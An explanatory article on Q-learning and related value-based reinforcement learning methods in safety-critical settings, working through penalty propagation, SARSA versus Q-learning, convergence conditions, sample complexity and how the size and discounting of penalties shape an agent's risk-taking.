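# Q-learning in safety-critical settings: how value-based agents learn from penalties and what can go wrong

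## The decision problem and what makes it safety-critical

Q-learning is a method for learning, by trial and error, how good each available action is in each situation. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and researchers have since applied it and its neural-network versions to games, robots, driving and drug dosing. These systems represent harm as a negative reward, or penalty. On a road or a hospital ward, unlike in a game, the penalty can stand for a real injury. Someone has to decide how large that penalty should be, and a program that learns only from its own experience has to cause the injury before it can learn from the penalty.

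### A robot that collects cans

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), explains the vocabulary with an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The agent is the program that makes the robot's high-level decisions. Its environment is everything it cannot change at will, including the robot's motors and battery. The state is what the agent knows when it chooses an action, which here is only whether the battery is high or low. The agent can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, a person has to rescue the robot, and the agent receives a penalty of −3.

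A sequence of steps with a natural end, such as one game or one car journey, is an episode. The robot's work has no such end, although a designer could cut it into working days. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state: "search when high, recharge when low" is a complete policy for this robot. (Some policies give probabilities instead of a single action.)

The agent's goal is the total reward over time, so a good policy may give up a can now for more cans later. To keep the total finite when the work never ends, and to make early rewards count for more, designers shrink each reward by a discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future. The discounted total, or return, is

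G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives a helpful way to read γ: it amounts to assuming that the interaction has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, so the agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. For a controller that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95, that is two seconds.

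### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability that the agent lands in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. The agent usually does not know this function. If it did, and the problem were small, it could compute the best policy without trial and error.

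The word "Markov" means that the probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state more than on the world. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. The can-collecting robot's state could easily fail this requirement. If a battery that has read "low" for an hour is more likely to die than one that has just dropped to "low", a two-level gauge reading is not enough, and the state should also include how long the battery has been low. The same problem arises if a patient's state includes blood pressure but not the drug a nurse gave ten minutes ago.

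### Q-values, and how to read a policy off them

The Q-value, or action value, of a state and action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts by a given policy π afterwards. In symbols,

Q_π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The Q-values of the best possible policy carry the symbol Q*.

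Some numbers make this concrete. Let a successful search bring two cans on average and a wait one can. Let a search on a high battery run it down to low 30% of the time, let a search on a low battery strand the robot 40% of the time, and let γ be 0.9. The optimal Q-values are then:

| Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15.75 | 15.17 | not available |
| Low | 13.32 | 13.76 | 14.17 |

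The policy chooses the action with the largest entry in each row, called the greedy action, so the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. Recharging earns nothing immediately, but it puts the robot in the high state one step later, where the best action is worth 15.75. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives the 14.17 in the table. The agent can use the table without a model of batteries or offices because each entry already accounts for the action's later consequences. Q-learning fills in such a table from experience, adjusting one entry slightly after each action.

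Methods of this kind are value-based, meaning that the agent learns values and derives its policy from them. Policy-based methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected return. Murphy compares the two approaches. Policy-gradient methods, the main policy-based kind, provably converge to a local optimum for many kinds of policy. They can also handle continuous actions such as a steering angle, for which finding the largest Q-value is hard. But their estimates can be very noisy, which slows learning. Q-learning can learn from actions that somebody else chose, including human demonstrations, which matters a good deal where experiments are dangerous. However, its values may diverge when an approximation replaces the table. Many systems combine the two as "actor-critic" methods, in which a learned value function guides changes to the policy, and much of the recent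 work on safety uses these rather than pure Q-learning.

### What makes a setting safety-critical

Running out of battery has mild consequences for the can-collecting robot. Somebody rescues and recharges it, and it continues in the high state, the same state it would have reached by recharging itself. The only penalty is the loss of three cans' worth of reward.

Real harm often cannot be undone. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: a robot arm that exceeds its torque limit once may suffer permanent damage, a chemical plant that exceeds its pressure limit once may explode, and a patient may die. An agent that learns by making mistakes cannot learn from a mistake it does not survive. Harm can also become unavoidable before it happens. A car speeding toward a wall can reach a point where neither braking nor steering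 will prevent the crash. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as viable if some policy keeps the system out of failure for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. Other authors often call the set of these states the safe set. The agent has to stay inside this set, but a penalty attached to the crash arrives only after the agent has left it.

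Rare accidents cause a different problem. If a search on a low battery strands the robot in the example 10% of the time instead of 40%, the optimal policy changes. Searching on a low battery is now worth 15.98, compared with 15.36 for recharging, so the robot never recharges by choice and is stranded about once in every thirteen decisions. When the risk was 40%, it was never stranded. The new policy is still optimal because stranding is now rare enough for the expected reward from searching to outweigh the penalty. García and Fernández (2015) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare outcomes that are very bad.

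If a dead battery permanently ended the robot's operation, and with it all future rewards, recharging would again have the higher value at the same 10% risk, 14.17 compared with 12.98. But injuring a pedestrian does not reduce the agent's future rewards unless a designer specifies that loss.

A rare harm is also hard to learn about. If an action causes injury once in 10,000 tries, an agent that has tried it 10,000 times still has a 37% chance of never having seen the injury, in which case the penalty has had no effect on the action's Q-value. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) describes how the same difficulty arises as a policy gets safer, because violations become rarer and provide less of the signal that would keep it safe. Neglecting rare states is a strength in ordinary tasks, but safety engineers care about exactly those states. Sutton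 and Barto give the example of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's expert-level backgammon program, which may play badly in a large share of all possible positions without much consequence, since those positions hardly ever come up against experts.

Penalties can also arrive well after the actions that caused them. A drug may damage a kidney days after the dose, and a lane change may cause a collision several manoeuvres later. The agent has to trace the penalty back through every step in between, and the discount factor shrinks it at each one. With γ = 0.95 and ten decisions a second, a penalty ten seconds ahead keeps only about 0.6% of its size, so choosing γ is partly a safety decision.

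Finally, the agent may see only part of the state. A camera image of a door could come from many corridors, and two patients with the same blood pressure may be in very different danger. If a safe case and a dangerous case look alike to the agent, they share one row of the table, and the Q-values in that row average over both. The exact solution is to compute probabilities over the hidden states and plan with them, which Murphy calls wildly intractable in general. Designers instead use simpler fixes, such as giving the agent its last few observations or using a neural network with memory. These help, but the agent will typically not plan an action just to gather information, as a doctor does when ordering a test before treatment.

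### Three different questions about safety

Calling a learning system "safe" can mean that it does no harm while it learns, that its final policy does no harm, or that there is good reason to believe, before anyone uses it, that it will do no harm. A system can be safe in one of these senses without being safe in another.

Two agents can perform about equally well after training even if one failed far more often while learning. Eisele and colleagues found this when they trained several methods, none of them plain Q-learning, to control a simulated walking robot. One was PPO-Lagrangian, an established policy-based method that penalizes failures and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. Another was their own method, which learns a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to train a filter that corrects dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. The two ended with about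 equal performance on the walking task, but the new method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training.

In simulation those extra failures do no harm, so a designer with a trustworthy simulator can ignore safety during training. Without one, training may be the most dangerous part of the project. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that many methods lead to serious violations during training, particularly when the agent tries new states or actions, which it must do to learn. According to Eisele and colleagues' summary of the literature, methods that aim only for a safe final policy often need little prior knowledge, while methods that keep training safe typically assume a lot, such as known or stable dynamics or a safe initial controller. Their own method needs less prior knowledge, but it still needs a definition of failure and initial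 data, which someone has to collect.

Judging whether a policy is safe requires evidence. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the Safety Gym benchmark's recommendation to report the finished policy's task performance and constraint satisfaction, along with "safety regret", the excess harm summed over training. These measures don't establish how the policy will behave in a new environment. Bista lists "safe in simulation, bad in deployment" among the common failures, with disturbances missing from the simulator as a likely cause.

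To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a policy causes harm in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs to run about 30,000 independent episodes under realistic conditions without any harm. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) includes formal verification among the field's techniques. Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that the learned policy stays within stated bounds. The proof is about a model of the environment, so it holds in the real environment only as far as the model is accurate.

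### Two families of methods

García and Fernández gave the field its standard classification in 2015. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return when it is important to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The definition therefore covers work on either of the first two questions. Their classification sorts methods by what each one changes.

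One family of methods changes the objective. The agent may maximise its worst possible return, subtract a measure of risk from the expected return, or maximise return while keeping some other quantity within a limit. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, leaving out a small term common to both. The first policy's worst-case return is 266 points lower than the second's. Given enough experience, ordinary Q-learning would choose the first policy, while an agent maximising its worst possible return would choose the second.

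The other family of methods leaves the objective alone and changes how the agent explores. The agent may start from prior knowledge, learn from a teacher's demonstrations, ask for advice, or use a measure of risk to decide which actions to try. The winning entry in the helicopter-control task of a 2009 competition started with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, so it avoided many of the crashes an agent learning from scratch would have had.

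The two families overlap, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. But changing the objective mainly affects the final policy, while changing exploration mainly affects the learning phase. Neither gives grounds for confidence in the agent before it is used.

Kushwaha and colleagues report that the constrained approach, a branch of the first family, has since become the prevalent one. In this approach, the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate measure of harm within a limit. They also define the goal more strictly than the 2015 survey did, as satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. The usual algorithms fall short of that goal. They commonly enforce the limit by increasing the penalty for harm whenever the agent exceeds it, and Bista warns that the agent can go on violating the constraint while the penalty adjusts. The limit also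 normally applies to an average over many runs, which Eisele and colleagues consider too weak for problems such as collision avoidance, where one violation may be catastrophic. For limits that must hold at every step, many designers add a separate filter that checks each action before the system carries it out.

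## How a table of action values learns from a penalty

Q-learning's table starts out as a set of guesses, often all zeros. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes the entry for s and a as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the reward the agent has just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, according to the current table. The term in square brackets is the difference between the target and the old entry. The step size α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference that the update adds to the old entry. With α = 0.5, the new entry is halfway between the old entry and the target. When an action ends the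 episode, there is no next state, so the target is r.

Watkins set out Q-learning in his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, according to Royal Holloway, a University of London college. A penalty enters the update target like any other reward. The agent has no model of the world, so it can learn about danger only through the reward r and the maximum action value in the next state. The maximum conveys less about danger than one might expect, because it reflects only the highest-valued action.

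### Two junctions and a crash

For example, suppose an agent travels through a small road network, starting every trip at junction A. It can take a detour, which ends the trip with a reward of 5, or a narrow road, which gives a reward of −1 and leads to junction B. At B, turning right ends the trip with a reward of 10, and turning left ends it in a crash with a penalty of −100. The step size is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every table entry starts at zero. The agent takes the narrow road on its first three trips. At B, it turns left on the first trip, right on the second, and either way on the third.

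| Trip | Turn at B | Target for the narrow road | Q(A, narrow) | Q(B, left) | Q(B, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 | −0.5 | −50 | 0 |
| 2 | right | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 | −0.75 | −50 | 5 |
| 3 | either | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 | 1.375 | −50 or −75 | 7.5 or 5 |

On the first trip the agent updates the narrow road's entry as soon as it reaches B. Both entries at B are still zero, so the target is −1 and the narrow road's entry drops to −0.5. Then the agent turns left and crashes, and Q(B, left) falls to −50. On the second trip the target is still −1 despite the crash, because the best action at B is the untried right turn, whose entry is zero. The agent then turns right and earns 10, which raises Q(B, right) to 5, so on the third trip the target for the narrow road is 3.5.

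The crash penalty never affects the values at A, because the target there uses only the best entry at B. The two small drops come from the narrow road's own reward of −1. Further crashes would push Q(B, left) closer to −100 without changing anything at A. In the long run, the entries at B settle at 10 and −100, and the narrow road's value settles at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is higher than the detour's 5. It would settle at 8 however large the crash penalty was.

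For an agent that always turns right at B, 8 is the correct value. The penalty for turning left is stored at B, where the agent needs it, and the agent has no reason to avoid a road because of a turn it won't take. But an agent that is still exploring sometimes does turn left.

### When a penalty does travel backwards

The optimal Q-values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, use as the starting point of their analysis:

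Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average over s′ of max Q*(s′, a′))

The equation averages over random outcomes and maximises over the agent's actions. A penalty therefore moves back from a state to earlier ones only when every action in that state is bad, or when harm can occur whatever the agent chooses.

If a barrier now blocks the right turn at B and hitting it gives a reward of −20, no action at B is good. The best entry at B is −20, so the narrow road is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, and the agent takes the detour. The value passed back to A comes from the least bad outcome at B, so the −100 on the left still has no effect at A.

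In a longer chain, the penalty spreads back through every state from which harm is unavoidable, shrinking by a factor of γ at each step, and stops at the first state that offers a safe way out. In that state, it lowers the values of the actions that lead to harm but does not change the value of the best action. So in a deterministic environment, a converged table marks the edge of the safe set, where the agent has to act to avoid harm, provided the penalty outweighs any reward the agent can collect before the crash.

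The harm must occur repeatedly before the penalty lowers the value of the action that made it unavoidable, because each update carries information back by only one step. For example, a car may be heading for a wall, with three states between the fatal action and the impact and no way out of any of them. The first crash changes only the last state's entry, and the entry for the fatal action doesn't fall until the fourth. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a penalty of −100, the fourth crash lowers that entry by about 4.6.

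Storing experience can reduce the number of crashes. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, note that the steps an agent learns from need not be consecutive, and that it can reuse steps it has stored. If the agent replayed the steps of its first crash from last to first, it would carry the penalty back through all of them without a second crash. Watkins and Dayan warn that reuse biases the values towards the sample the agent happened to see, which is a serious concern when that sample contains only one accident.

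Now suppose that the right turn is open but that falling rocks cause the same crash on 5% of right turns. The right turn is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5, and the narrow road is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05, so the agent takes the detour. No choice at B removes the risk, so it lowers the value of taking the narrow road at A. As with the can-collecting robot's battery, making the accident rarer reverses the choice. If rocks fell on 3% of right turns, the narrow road would be worth 5.03 and the agent would take it.

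Whether a mishap counts as chance or as choice depends on where the designer draws the line between agent and environment. If the steering sometimes goes left when the agent commands "right", and the table records commands, then the slip belongs to the environment and its penalty spreads back to the values of earlier actions. If the agent itself turns left at random to explore, the crash is just as bad, but the penalty stays in the values at B.

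### Counting the agent's own mistakes: SARSA and Expected SARSA

SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning that does count exploration. Its name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Where Q-learning's target contains the best action in the next state, SARSA's contains the action a′ that the agent actually takes there:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

On the third trip in the example, SARSA's update to Q(A, narrow) depends on which way the agent turns at B. If the agent turns right, the entry becomes 1.375 as before. If it turns left, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −46, and the entry falls to −23.375. Because that turn is random, SARSA's estimates can fluctuate widely.

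Expected SARSA removes that source of noise by replacing the value of the single next action with the average value of all possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities under the current policy. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen et al., 2009) showed that this lowers the variance of the updates and so permits larger step sizes, up to 1 when the environment is deterministic.

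If the agent uses epsilon-greedy exploration with epsilon at 0.1, it acts at random one time in ten. Half of those random actions at B are left turns, so it turns left there 5% of the time. Averaging B's action values with these probabilities makes B worth 4.5 and the narrow road 3.05. These are the same figures as when rocks fall on 5% of right turns, because Expected SARSA averages over the agent's own exploration as well as over chance events in the environment. The detour, worth 5, now has a higher value than the narrow road.

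Q-learning's value of 8 for the narrow road is correct for an agent that has stopped exploring, while Expected SARSA's 3.05 is correct for one that keeps exploring at this rate. If exploration continues, an agent that follows Q-learning's table takes the narrow road on 95% of its trips and crashes on about 48 trips in every 1,000. An agent that follows Expected SARSA's table mostly takes the detour and crashes on 2 or 3 trips in every 1,000. Its average discounted return is also higher, at 4.90 per trip compared with 3.15.

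Once exploration stops, the ranking reverses. The agent with Q-learning's table takes the narrow road, always turns right, never crashes and collects 8. If the designer freezes the other table at the same moment, its agent keeps taking the detour and collects only 5, even though the narrow road is no longer dangerous.

A designer can also let Expected SARSA keep learning while epsilon shrinks. Once epsilon falls below about 0.06, the narrow road has a higher value than the detour, and the two methods agree on the route. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, cite the general result that SARSA converges to the optimal Q-values only if its policy can come arbitrarily close to the greedy one.

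At an epsilon of 0.05, Expected SARSA values the narrow road at 5.53, so the agent switches to it and crashes on about 24 trips in 1,000. Halving the exploration rate has therefore increased crashes tenfold. The method correctly accounts for both the risk from exploration and the reward, but it sets no limit on acceptable harm, so a small improvement in the odds can be enough to send the agent down the dangerous road.

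According to Singh et al., an off-policy method such as Q-learning can, at least conceptually, keep exploration separate from control, because it may update on "hypothetical actions" that the agent did not execute. An on-policy method cannot, because it learns the value of the policy it is following. The separation is useful to a designer who trains the agent in a trustworthy simulator and then switches exploration off. If the agent will keep exploring among people, the on-policy values describe what will happen to those people.

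### The cliff-walking experiment

Sutton and Barto's textbook contains the best-known demonstration of this difference. The world is a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode continues until the agent reaches the goal, and rewards are not discounted. Both Q-learning and SARSA explored with epsilon at 0.1.

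Q-learning found the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge. SARSA learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Over the 500 episodes plotted, Q-learning collected less reward per episode than SARSA, because exploration occasionally sent the agent over the edge.

Each move along the edge has a 2.5% chance of being a random step down, and there are about ten such moves, so the agent falls on roughly one attempt in four. These falls lower the average score to around −50 per episode, whereas the same path without exploration takes 13 moves and scores −13. Sutton and Barto add that both methods would end up on the shortest path if epsilon shrank gradually.

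The original evidence was weak because the curves came from a single run, smoothed, according to the caption of an earlier version of the figure reproduced in lecture slides from McGill University (2026). The comparison by van Seijen and colleagues, which Sutton and Barto reprint in part, is much stronger. It averages 50,000 runs for performance over the first 100 episodes and 10 runs for performance over 100,000 episodes. Expected SARSA did better than both other methods at every step size.

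In the cliff experiment, Q-learning first found a path some way from the edge, then moved the path closer to it as its values improved. Its policy improved in theory, but its actual results got worse, which is worrying for safety. At large step sizes, SARSA's values diverged, and it did worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) reports the same pattern in a version of the task with a much milder penalty for falling, only 5 compared with 1 for each step. Q-learning quickly formed a rough estimate of the optimal values and then walked along the edge, falling now and then, while Expected SARSA soon learned to keep away. G-learning, the method proposed in the paper, avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA and converged faster to the correct values.

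In all of these cliff experiments, an agent that falls goes on learning, in most versions from the starting square, and can fall thousands of times. The experiments are good evidence about how the two kinds of target differ, and the arithmetic of the two junctions explains why. But the experiments offer little guidance on problems where the agent cannot continue after its first fall.

### What the convergence theorem asks for

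Watkins's thesis outlined a proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values, Q*, and Watkins and Dayan gave the full proof. For a finite problem with a separate table entry for each state-action pair, the entries converge to Q* with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The proof uses an imagined card game. The agent writes each step of its experience on a card (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) and stacks the cards in order. To take action a in state s, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, and accepts it with a probability equal to the step size the agent used for that step. If the player rejects the card, the search continues down the deck. An accepted card gives the reward and the next state, and play continues with the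 cards beneath it.

Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this card game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real world, so the Q-values approach the real world's optimal values. The deck contains only the agent's past experiences, so it doesn't include harms the agent has never encountered.

Rewards are easy to bound, but this condition rules out expressing "never do this" as a penalty of minus infinity. For each entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first requirement lets the agent correct any starting error, however large, and the second makes random fluctuations die away. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both.

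Many designers keep the step size constant instead, which matters for rare accidents. Suppose the right turn's entry is 10 when rocks strike for the first time. With α = 0.5, the entry drops to −45. After ten safe right turns it is back at 9.95, so the table retains almost no trace of the accident. Nanda and Chen prove a bound with the same shape for constant step sizes in general. In their bound, the part of the error that comes from the starting values shrinks quickly, leaving a part that does not shrink with more updates and is larger for larger step sizes.

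The remaining condition, that the agent keep trying every action in every state without end, conflicts with safety. At junction B it means an unlimited number of crashes. Epsilon-greedy exploration meets the condition because the agent never stops turning left. If a designer prevents the crashes by ruling out that turn, the theorem no longer applies. Watkins and Dayan grant that this may be a "strong condition", but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. An action that the agent has stopped trying might be better than its record so far suggests.

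Where harm is permanent, the condition cannot hold. Nanda and Chen prove that when the agent cannot keep returning to some of the states, then for any step sizes there are starting values from which the largest error in the table never falls below some fixed amount. This happens because an entry changes only when the agent visits it. The two-junction example avoids the problem because every trip starts again at A, which assumes that somebody supplies a new car, as a simulator does at no cost.

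### How much experience it takes

Convergence "in the end" may come very late. Li and colleagues list a 2003 bound by Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour for the 1/n step size that contains the factor 2 to the power 1/(1 − γ). That is about 1,000 for γ = 0.9 and more than 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. With better step sizes, Li and colleagues proved that the number of samples Q-learning needs is at most of the order

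|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ e²)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and e is the largest error allowed in any entry. Rewards are scaled between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and it assumes a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action on demand. Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the agent plans 100 steps ahead instead of 10, multiplies the bound by 10,000.

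The scale of the rewards matters when one penalty is very large. In the two-junction problem, one-step rewards range from −100 to 10. To tell the narrow road (value 8) from the detour (value 5), the agent must estimate each value with an error below 1.5, which is little more than 1% of that range. If the crash penalty were −10, the same error would be 7.5% of the range, and the bound would be about 30 times smaller.

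Li and colleagues also showed that the fourth power is not an artefact of their proof, by building a problem with four states and at most two actions in each on which plain Q-learning needs that many samples. It needs them because taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to overestimate values. The best possible methods need only the third power. At γ = 0.99 the difference is a factor of 100, which is a strong argument against plain Q-learning wherever each sample carries a risk, as in the clinical trials that Chen, Chi and colleagues mention in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They report that model-based algorithms, which first estimate the transition probabilities and rewards and then compute a policy from them, achieve optimal sample use even when data are very scarce, but need more memory and computation.

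Outside a simulator, the agent learns from one continuous stream of experience and cannot request the samples it lacks. For this case, Li and colleagues' bound replaces |S||A| with 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Peng, 2026) keeps this main term but tightens the other term, which covers the time needed to reach every pair. The earlier bound multiplied that time by the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and Peng shows that this factor is unnecessary.

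The two junctions illustrate the effect of 1/μ. If a fixed behaviour policy takes the narrow road 95% of the time and turns left on 5% of its visits to B, left turns at B make up 2.4% of all its steps. If it takes the detour 95% of the time, they make up 0.24%, and the main term of the bound is ten times as large, so learning from cautious data takes longer. But the number of visits to the rarest combination over that period is μ × 1/(μ(1 − γ)⁴e²), and μ cancels. The rarest combination in this example is the crash, so caution spreads the crashes over a longer time without reducing the number that the guarantee requires.

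Exploring less also has a drawback, because it slows learning. Nanda and Chen studied agents that follow their current Q-values but take some random actions. Their upper bound on the experience these agents need grows by a factor of at least 64 when the rate of random actions is halved. The bound may be pessimistic, but their simulations confirmed that such agents learn more slowly than agents whose data come from a fixed exploratory policy. With a high rate of random actions, an agent learns quickly, but its behaviour continues to differ from the policy it has learned.

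These are worst-case figures for making every entry accurate, which is a stricter standard than most designers need. In the deterministic version of the example, seven crashes bring Q(B, left) within 1 of its true value. The first crash moves it to −50, only half its true value, but from then on the greedy choice at B is to turn right. For avoiding harm, the order of the entries matters far more than their accuracy. A designer who already knew what lay to the left could make even that first crash unnecessary by starting the entry at −100 or removing the action from the table.

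## Choosing the size and timing of a penalty

A penalty works as a price. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that saves 1 unit of reward per trip but leads to a crash once in 1,000 uses. With a crash penalty of P, the shortcut costs P/1,000 per use on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it unless P exceeds 1,000. If a unit stands for one second of travel, a designer who sets P at 1,000 has valued a crash at about 17 minutes. More generally, the agent accepts a risk whenever

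p × P < b

where p is the probability of harm and b is the benefit. A finite penalty therefore prohibits nothing outright. It rules out actions whose risk is above b/P and permits the rest. At P = 2,000 the agent gives up this shortcut, but it takes another that saves just as much and crashes once in 2,500 uses. A fleet that used the second shortcut 100,000 times a day would crash 40 times a day, with every robot following the optimal policy.

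Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter. Multiplying every reward by ten, including the penalty, leaves the policy unchanged, so a crash penalty of −100 can be judged only against the agent's other rewards. Different harms also need different penalties. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot that had to reach a goal past discs it could drive over for a penalty and blocks it should never hit. They note that designers commonly add such safety penalties to the main cost function, which is then hard to tune, especially where risks vary.

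### The price of a crash the agent has rarely seen

As with the one-in-10,000 injury, an agent that tries the first shortcut 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never crashing. If it never crashes, it learns the same values whether P is 2,000 or 2 million.

Even after a crash, the size of the penalty matters less than one might expect. Suppose the ordinary route is worth 0 and the penalty P is 2,000, so the shortcut's true value is 1 − 2 = −1. After a long run of safe trips, a Q-learning agent with a step size of 0.1 estimates the shortcut's value at 1. A crash lowers this estimate to −199. The agent then takes the shortcut only when exploring, but each safe trip on it moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance back towards 1. After 51 such trips the estimate is above 0, and the shortcut is again the greedy action.

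When the penalty P is 20,000, the crash lowers the Q-table entry to −1,999, but 73 safe uses restore it. If the agent explores with an epsilon of 0.1, increasing the penalty tenfold reduces its long-run crash rate by only about a sixth.

A smaller step size helps more, because the entry then averages over more trips. With a step size of 0.0001 and P = 2,000, the entry would typically stay within about half a unit of −1. But the agent would have to use the shortcut about 10,000 times, and so crash about ten times, before the entry got most of the way to −1.

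### What discounting does to a distant crash

An agent with discount factor γ values a −100 crash 50 steps ahead at −100 × γ⁵⁰, which is −7.7 at γ = 0.95 and −60.5 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, the agent would accept a certain crash 50 steps later in exchange for a reward of 8 now. If the shortcut's crash came 50 steps after the choice, the penalty needed to deter the agent would rise from 1,000 to about 13,000 at γ = 0.95, or to about 1,650 at γ = 0.99.

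The discount applies per step, not per second, so changing the control rate changes how much a future crash counts. For a controller that acts ten times a second, 50 steps take five seconds. If an engineer doubles the rate and leaves γ at 0.95, a crash five seconds away is 100 steps ahead and counts as only −0.6. To preserve its weight, the engineer has to raise γ to about 0.975, the square root of 0.95.

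If every episode is sure to end, a designer can avoid discounting by setting γ to 1. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) does this for an agent that chooses doses in simulated early-stage drug trials and is trained with a policy-based method. Each dose-limiting toxic reaction brings a penalty of 0.05, which lowers the return by the same amount whether the reaction occurs in the first patient or the last. In a task with no natural end, γ has to stay below 1, and values close to 1 can greatly increase the amount of experience Q-learning needs.

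### Too small: the agent accepts the harm

If the penalty is too small, training can look successful because the reward climbs and levels off, even though the agent still crashes at a rate that more training doesn't reduce. The designer will notice this only by counting crashes separately from reward.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared a low penalty of 1 with a high penalty of 1,000 for each step outside the safe region. They used soft actor-critic rather than Q-learning. In one task, a simulated wheeled vehicle had to follow a weaving path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, although the safe lane ends at 1.8 metres. In the other, a simulated drone had to fly a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a permitted ceiling. Following either path perfectly therefore means breaking the safety rule. For each task and penalty, they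 trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Penalty per unsafe step | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 8.12 m |
| Vehicle | 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | none |
| Drone | 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m |
| Drone | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m |

The reward function explains the vehicle's 1.8%. At the widest point of the path, a vehicle that stops at the lane's edge is 0.7 metres off course, and the reward function subtracts about 7.6 per step for that error. The penalty for leaving the lane is only 1, so leaving was the right choice for the low-penalty agents under this reward function.

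The high penalty made the vehicle safe, but more cautious than safety required. Yun and colleagues also tested their own method, which uses a model of the dynamics to correct each unsafe action before the vehicle takes it. This method had no violations either, and its typical error was 0.53 metres, less than half that of the high-penalty agents. On the drone task, its error was 0.59 metres. The fixed penalty of 1,000 did beat a version of soft actor-critic that used a Lagrange multiplier to adjust its penalty during training. That version was safe in 30.0% of vehicle episodes and 58.6% of drone episodes. Since the two fixed penalties differ by a factor of 1,000, the experiment can't show whether a value in between would have kept the vehicle safe while making it less cautious.

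### Too large: the agent freezes

A penalty that suits a trained agent can be far too large for a beginner. Suppose the reward is 10 for crossing a room, 0 for standing still and −1,000 for crashing. An agent that crashes on one crossing in 1,000 averages a reward of about 9 per attempt. A beginner that crashes on one crossing in five averages −192, so it does better to stand still and may never practise enough to improve. SARSA faces this problem directly because its values include the agent's own mistakes. Q-learning's target leaves out exploratory mistakes, but a chance crash early in training can have the same effect.

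During training, crashes and completed tasks both fall to zero, and episodes run to the time limit. The results look excellent if only crashes are counted.

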